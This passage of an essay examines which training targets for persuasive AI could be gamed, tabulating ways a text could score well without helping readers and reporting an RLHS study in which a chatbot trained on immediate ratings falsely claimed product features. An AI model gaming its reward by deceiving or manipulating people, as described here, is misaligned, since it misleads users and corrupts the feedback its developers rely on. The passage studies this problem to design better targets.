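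Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues more broadly that the strong effects found in studies have not appeared outside them. This is a fair challenge, although an effect of a point or two in a real campaign would be hard to notice without a randomised experiment. The result from Velez and colleagues also provides little evidence about people who choose to ask an AI how to vote, since they seek out the exposure themselves.

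### Training for lasting change

One response to fragile opinions is to score opinion a month later rather than immediately. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, criticise researchers for treating persuasion as short-term attitude change, and want them to study longer-term outcomes such as lasting changes in belief. This seems clearly right for research, but a delayed score could be a worse training target than an immediate one, because a system would then learn whatever makes opinions last, whether or not they are well founded.

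A vivid false story might do well on such a score. If Kelman is right, a text that ties support for the car charge to Ruth's friendships might too. If the score were opinion after a counterargument, the system could raise it by teaching readers stock replies to correct objections, or by telling them that car manufacturers pay all critics of the charge. A reader can resist every objection without having good reasons, as the example of the bicycle-shop owner shows.

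So far there is little evidence that AI can be made to do this. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* found that GPT-4 could not raise people's confidence, but the researchers had only instructed it to do so, not trained it. The Old Bailey models also invented few claims before they were trained.

### Other targets

A developer could score several things other than immediate opinion, and a system could find a way to do well on each without helping the reader:

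| Target | What it would detect | How a text could score well anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion after a month | Effects that fade | Vivid falsehoods, or an appeal to group loyalty |
| Opinion after the best counterargument | Support that collapses when challenged | Stock replies, or distrust of all critics |
| Accuracy of the claims | Invented evidence | True claims that leave out the context |
| Reader's ability to state both sides | Support without understanding | Phrases that readers memorise, or a false balance |

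Effects on opinion are also harder to measure after a delay. If 40% of an effect remains and answers vary as much as before, a developer needs about six times as many people to measure it with the same relative precision (1 ÷ 0.4² = 6.25), even if nobody drops out. Each round of training would take a month.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, found a way to avoid waiting for the consequences of advice when they can be simulated. In their main example, a chatbot helps a customer choose a product, such as a television with a particular screen resolution. Normally the customer rates the conversation at once, so the chatbot can earn a high rating by falsely claiming that a television has the feature. In their method, a simulated customer decides what to buy, another model simulates what happens next, and only then does the customer give a rating. The simulated outcome does not depend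 on what the chatbot said about the product, so the chatbot gains nothing by raising false hopes.

Two hundred people then tested the trained chatbots and rated the service from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether their purchase met their requirements.

| How the researchers trained the chatbot | Rating before learning the outcome | Rating after | Share who regretted the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
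| On immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| On ratings after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost identical, so a developer who looked only at them would have had no reason to prefer the better chatbot. The example of messages A and B shows the same pattern for opinion instead of satisfaction. The method is harder to apply to politics, because Colin and a shift worker may disagree about the car charge even after seeing all its effects, while a television's resolution is a matter of fact. An accurate simulation could still check the factual parts of a message, such as a prediction about bus fares.

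Accuracy is easier to score than readers' later opinions. Costello and colleagues found that simply telling an AI to use only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote conspiracy theories. In the Old Bailey experiment, combining guidance on acceptable strategies with penalties for misleading ones gave a better balance between persuasion and honesty than either did alone. Training the models to detect invented claims did not reliably make them more honest. An accuracy score would still miss an article that gives correct bus fares to distract readers from cuts to the night buses.

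Asking readers to state both sides would catch some of those omissions. After a conversation, Ruth would write the best case for the car charge and the best case against it, and graders who did not know her opinion would mark both. The system would gain nothing by persuading her either way. The test is close to Mill's demand that people know the opposing case. It suits questions on which informed people disagree better than settled ones, because a reader could learn to argue eloquently for yearly chest X-rays without learning that the evidence is against them. Graders might also reward fluent writing, which would bring back the bias towards style.

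A developer could combine the last two targets by rejecting texts with inaccurate claims and choosing from the rest the ones that leave readers best able to state both sides. Such a system might tell Ruth about the child with asthma, the exemptions and the nurse who has no bus home. Her support might then return to 50, which would be a failure if the system were scored on immediate persuasion.
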